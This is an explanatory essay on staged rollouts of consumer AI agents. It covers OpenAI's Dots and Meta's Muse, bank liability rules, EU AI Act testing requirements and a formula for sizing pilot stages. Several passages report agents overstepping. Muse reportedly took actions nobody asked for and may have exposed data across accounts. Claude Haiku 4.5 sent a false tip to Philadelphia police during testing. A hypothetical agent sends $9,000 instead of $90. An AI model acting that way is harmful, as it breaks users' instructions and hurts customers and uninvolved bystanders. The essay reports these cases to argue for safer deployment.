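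In September 2026 OpenAI and Meta both launched agents that act for users across many services. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to people who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

Subscription tiers are a convenient way to limit the number of users, but they sort people by how much they pay. Those who buy the most expensive plan may also connect more accounts and delegate more work, so each could have more at stake than a later user. A rollout staged by risk would admit people on any plan and restrict what the agent can do at first, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them. The expansion to the $20 plan is too recent to judge its results.

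Meta set fewer barriers to access. It launched Muse for adults on 8 September (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and the agent is free (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

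Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as secure and private. On 18 November Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Muse had taken actions nobody had asked for. In posts that Reuters saw, employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. The posts do not prove a leak. But if the employees were right, a tester who used one account at a time could not have found the fault, though a test with thousands of invented accounts running at once might have.

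A slower start would have reduced the number of people affected by any fault. A problem in one account in 1,000 affects about ten people in a first stage of 10,000 accounts, but 10,000 people in a first stage of 10 million. The smaller stage would probably not have alerted Meta to a fault as rare as one account in a million.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of the money at risk, though. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents, according to Landymore. A year earlier it had processed $40 billion over the same days, or 2,000 times as much. Many people who set up an agent evidently do not let it buy much yet. The lack of big shopping losses this autumn is therefore weak evidence of what will happen if they let their agents buy more.

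### Who bears the loss

The calculation so far assumes that the developer bears every loss. Suppose a pilot costs $20,000 to run and, as in the first example, has a 63% chance of preventing a loss of $100,000. On average, it prevents about $63,000 in losses. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the pilot saves it about $6,300, which is less than the pilot costs, so the developer has no financial reason to run it. Damage to its reputation could change that, but only if customers learn of the failures and know whom to blame.

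A company often pays when its chatbot gives customers wrong answers, as Air Canada did. Responsibility is harder to assign for personal agents, because the customer brings the agent to someone else's business. Speakers at a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* treated it as an open question who absorbs the loss when such an agent makes a mistake.

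Large American banks at first tried to keep these agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that in October Citi did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until it had built its own protections. Bank of America limited their access while it worked out who is liable, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. But the same month, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents inside customers' accounts.

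In November Citi changed its online user agreement to put the risk of using outside AI agents on the customer, as PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) cautions customers against using these agents and makes them solely responsible for an agent's instructions. The bank treats those instructions as authorised even if they go beyond what the customer told the agent to do, and it accepts no duty to investigate. Under these terms, if a customer asks an agent to pay a $90 bill and it sends $9,000, the bank can hold the customer responsible for the loss.

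US law may not let the bank go that far in every case. Regulation E, which covers many electronic payments by consumers, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 if the customer reports the problem within two days, as the banking software company Backbase explains. A contract can't waive that protection. But the regulation generally doesn't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the means of access, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote this exception with relatives and employees in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it also applies to software that a stranger has hijacked. Many wire transfers fall outside the regulation.

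The banks have a reasonable argument for keeping agents out, since they can't see what a customer told an agent and did not choose its developer. Keeping them out protects the banks' income as well as their customers, because agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. An economist at the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

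A customer can do little to reduce the risk except decline to use the agent or watch it closely, whereas a developer can run a million tests and a bank can cap transfers or hold them for a day. If the aim is to prevent losses cheaply, more of the liability should fall on the developer and the bank, which would then have reason to find failures early. They would probably pass some of the cost on to customers in fees or refuse risky customers.

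Bystanders are in the weakest position, and a company can harm them without running a pilot. In July 2026, during testing, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had signed no user agreement and had no way to leave the test. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), they marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

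### Consent and European law

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act (2024) cover real-world tests of AI systems before they go on the market, but only for systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that choose job applicants or judge whether someone can have credit. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it. An agent that interviews and hires people, as the one at Andon's café did, would probably fall within it if it did that work today under the full rules.

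A company that wants to test a high-risk system on the public must register the test, send a plan to the national authority and get its approval. In some countries, approval is automatic if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company is liable under ordinary law for any damage.

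The requirement for reversibility has much the same effect as a low *L* in the stage model. The time limit restricts how rare a failure the test can detect. At 20,000 conversations a month, a six-month test with no observed failures could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 40,000, even if staff would have noticed any failure. That may be enough to find common mistakes in sorting job applications, but not to rule out a rare and serious one.

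Consent also works better for users than for everyone else. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. It is unclear whether that includes a supplier who receives an agent's urgent email or an official who has to reject its drawing of a street. A company can't ask people for permission if it doesn't know the agent will contact them. It can require a human to approve such contact first, though this removes some of the behaviour the pilot was meant to reveal.

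Asking for consent in detail creates another difficulty, because someone who reads that a shop is testing whether its agent can be fooled may try to fool it. The shop can avoid much of this by telling customers what matters to them: that they are dealing with an AI on trial, what it can do with their money and data, how to reach a person, and who pays if it makes a mistake.

### The case against pilots

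Some harms are too severe to discover through public trials. If an agent can leak medical records, one failure may hurt thousands of people before the company learns anything, and a refund can't undo the leak. A pilot has low stakes only if a limit outside the model keeps them low, which is more realistic for an agent running a vending machine than for one working in a hospital. Even if a pilot is limited to 1,000 users, a leak of their medical records would be serious.

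A pilot can also include actions that can be reversed, such as a transfer that the bank holds for a day or an order that the shop can cancel. But nobody can unsend a letter or undo the effect of bad advice on someone in distress. For actions like these, the company can have the agent prepare the step and a person carry it out. The company would then learn what the agent would have done without letting it act on its own.

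Widening access in stages also delays the savings from an agent. Suppose each conversation that the retail chain's agent handles saves 50 cents compared with a human. If 10% of customers get the agent, the pilot of 20,000 conversations takes about 15 days, during which humans handle another 180,000. The delay costs $90,000, which is more than the $63,000 the pilot was worth in the simplest version of the model. The pilot would still make sense if the agent had several such flaws, or one that a published trick could make much worse. Giving half of the customers access would shorten the pilot to three days and reduce the cost of delay to $10,000. But staff would then have only three days to notice a problem, which is about how long the flaw in GPT-4o took to become clear.

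A company with competitors may skip the pilot, or run one without intending to act on the results. A pilot like that reassures people without making the product safer. Anthropic said its own pilot was urgent partly because other browser agents existed. That can be a fair argument for learning quickly, but any company in a race could make it.

The objection about unpaid testers is stronger than companies usually admit. The first people to try Claude for Chrome were paying for the Max plan, so Anthropic received both their money and their help. They had chosen to join a waitlist, and many presumably considered early access a fair return. That defence doesn't apply to people who encounter an agent without choosing to, such as a customer who can only request a refund through one.

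Compensation can help the pilot find flaws as well as make it fairer. Suppose the retail chain repays every customer who suffers a loss and adds $50 for each confirmed report. If this raised the chance of noticing a failure from 50% to 90%, the chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 flaw would rise from 63% to 83%, for about $90 in rewards. Some customers would then try to cause failures, which may be useful in a pilot with a cap but would make the measured failure rate a poor estimate of the rate under honest use. Rewards also don't help customers who never learn that the agent underpaid them, so the company has to find those customers in its own records.

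### When to move to the next stage

A company can work out how far to widen access from the largest loss it is prepared to accept. After a pilot without a noticed failure, the rule of three, adjusted for failures that staff miss, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(*n* × *d*). If the next stage has *n*′ conversations and the company can tolerate a loss of *B*, it should keep

*n*′ ≤ *B* × *n* × *d* / (3 × *L*)

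Suppose a company noticed no failures in a pilot of 20,000 conversations, had an even chance of noticing any that occurred, and has a budget of $10,000 for failures that cost $200 each. The next stage can then have about 167,000 conversations. If each failure costs $2,000, the limit is about 17,000, fewer than the pilot had, and the company should not expand. A cap that reduces the loss per failure to $20 would allow about 1.67 million.

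The formula is reliable only if its inputs are accurate and the next customers behave like the previous ones. Several other conditions should therefore hold before the company admits more people.

- **Staff have measured their chance of noticing failures.** They can put 50 wrong refunds into the records on purpose and see how many the usual checks find. Without such a test, *d* is a guess, and a silent pilot may simply have had poor records.
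- **The limits hold if the agent is completely fooled.** An engineer should request forbidden payments directly, without the model, and confirm that the software refuses them.
- **Somebody has practised switching the agent off.** The company should know how many minutes this takes, including at night, and what will happen to orders in progress.
- **The system is the one that customers tried.** After a change of model or payment system, or the removal of human approval, the company should go back to a smaller group, at least for the tasks affected.
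- **Doubts have had an answer.** If a tester thinks that something is wrong, somebody should turn the concern into a test before the launch, even when the average scores are good.
- **People who may lose money know whom to ask for it.** The company should settle who repays customers and outsiders before the first claim arrives, and set the money aside.

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down which result would make it stop widening access. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced the launch date will decide whether two failures in 20,000 conversations are too many.
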